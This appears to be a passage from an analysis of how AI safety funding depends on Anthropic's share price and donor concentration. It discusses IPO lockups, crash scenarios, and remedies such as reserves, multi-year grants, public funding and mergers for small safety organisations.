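Some evidence supports Chen's suspicion that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz are heavily exposed to AI. Tallinn has described his policy as roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved their Anthropic shares to a nonprofit in 2025. This stops them from profiting personally, but if the nonprofit still holds the shares, a fall in their price would leave it with less to give away.

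Much of the expected new money depends on Anthropic and OpenAI. TNW reported in September that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if the two companies went public. It also argued that independent scrutiny of AI companies was coming to depend on those companies' valuations. Anthropic has since gone public, selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026).

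The money that Anthropic and its employees have committed to charity is in shares, so the amount changes with the share price. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports an estimate of $156 billion, based on a price of about $95 a share. Two trading days later, at $87.64, the same shares were worth $144 billion. The $12 billion difference is more than twice all the philanthropic money that had gone into AI safety by mid-2026, which 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* puts at under $5 billion. AI safety groups will get only part of Anthropic's giving, but a small change in its share price could matter more to them than any decision by a grantmaker.

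Little of this money can be given away soon. Most shareholders may have to wait up to 180 days, until mid-May 2027, to sell or donate their shares. Anthropic's seven co-founders may have to hold most of theirs until November 2027. Their pledge to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, isn't legally binding. Employees can also put shares into donor-advised funds, which don't have to pay out money each year. A group that hires in January because it expects these gifts may run out of money before the first one arrives.

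Anthropic went public at an unsettled time for AI companies. Pollard reports that high borrowing costs, turmoil at the chipmaker Nvidia and warnings about AI's risks made skeptics doubt how much money donors would have to give. AI-related shares don't always move together, though. On November 23 the technology-heavy Nasdaq rose about 6% while Anthropic fell 1.4%. Having donors with different holdings therefore gives organizations some protection if one company struggles, but much less if investors lose confidence in the whole industry.

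European donors may not be a safe alternative. Macroscopic probably owes part of its wealth to Anthropic, Jan Beckers made his fortune in technology, and Astralis's donors can own AI shares. The dollar could also weaken during a crash, and the Berlin group would then get fewer dollars and fewer euros for each dollar.

One of Chen's commenters suggested that a crash might not matter much, because AI safety funding would be less valuable if AI had slowed down. That could be true if a technical limit caused the crash. If the cause was high interest rates or a government closing one company, existing models would be as dangerous as before. Governments might also become less willing to listen to people who had warned about powerful AI, because those people would look like alarmists.

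### How much protection growth provides

Manifund's estimates for individual funders add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Some money is counted twice, and the 2025 total leaves out Astralis, but giving has probably about tripled. If every funder halved its 2026 giving, the total would still be about $930 million, well above the 2025 total. An 80% cut would reduce it to $370 million, about a third below the 2025 total.

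Giving might fall less than share prices, because donors own other assets and many could give away a larger share of their remaining wealth. The field could therefore survive a fairly severe crash, but individual groups might not. If the field's budget returned to its 2025 level, an organization that had doubled its staff in 2026 could struggle to pay them. Funders short of money might also protect the large grantees they know best, most of which are in the Bay Area or London.

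### Groups that had to shrink

The founder of the Belgrade office ended up covering its rent, which is the clearest known example of a group outside the hubs running short of money. WhiteBox Research in Manila had to settle for the cheaper version of its second fellowship.

Both groups had failed to find a large core donor, which is probably a more common problem among new groups than losing one. The Simon Institute, by contrast, already had a second funder and a record of work with diplomats when FTX collapsed, so it was much easier to rescue. Closures are hard to count because a three-person group that runs out of money has little reason to publish a final report.

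### Which remedies work

Nobody has tested the possible remedies systematically, so the evidence is a handful of cases and some arithmetic.

**Reserves** are the best-supported protection because they help whatever the cause of the shortfall. ARC could set aside FTX's money because it hadn't needed to spend it. In the Berlin example, each extra €35,000 buys another month to look for a new donor. But a group can spend its reserves only once, and the Centre for Future Generations used up most of its Dutch foundation's reserve in one year. Small groups also struggle to build reserves from project grants, since donors usually expect them to spend the money on the project.

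Multi-year core grants protect a group well against delays and changes in a donor's priorities. Coefficient Giving gave BlueDot $25.6 million in general support over three years, which lets BlueDot hire without raising the same money every year. But a promise of later payments is worth little if the donor collapses, as ProPublica found. Payment in advance is safer, although a bankruptcy court may still ask for some of it back.

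The head of an animal welfare nonprofit told Pollard that having several donors probably helped the Simon Institute survive, and that people in effective altruism have learned not to rely too heavily on one funder. He expects medium-sized donors to play a large role. For a safety group, the most useful extra donor is one whose wealth is unrelated to AI, even if the gift is fairly small.

**Public money** offers this kind of independence. A signed European Research Council grant doesn't shrink when Anthropic's shares fall. But the grant ends on a fixed date and pays for only one research project, and most training programs can't get one. Governments also change priorities. For example, it is uncertain whether the UK AI Security Institute will run another alignment funding round.

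SaferAI supplements its donations with **earned income** from government customers. Contracts can make a short-term cash shortage worse, because customers often pay after the work is done. Income from AI companies would probably fall in the same crash that hurt donors, so government work is better protection.

The evidence is weakest for **mergers**. Timaeus joined Resolution, but Resolution had a very large grant, so this is little evidence of how a merger between two poor groups would go. A merger can save the cost of a second director and a second set of accounts, but it doesn't protect two groups with the same main donor from losing that donor. Joining a university or a fiscal sponsor instead might save nearly as much, provided the host has its own reserves.

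A group with only a few months of savings can't do all of this at once. It can start by asking its main donor for a decision date early enough to give staff proper notice if the answer is no. The donor loses almost nothing by agreeing. A Czech group with six months of savings would need the answer within two months after its grant ends, and preferably before.
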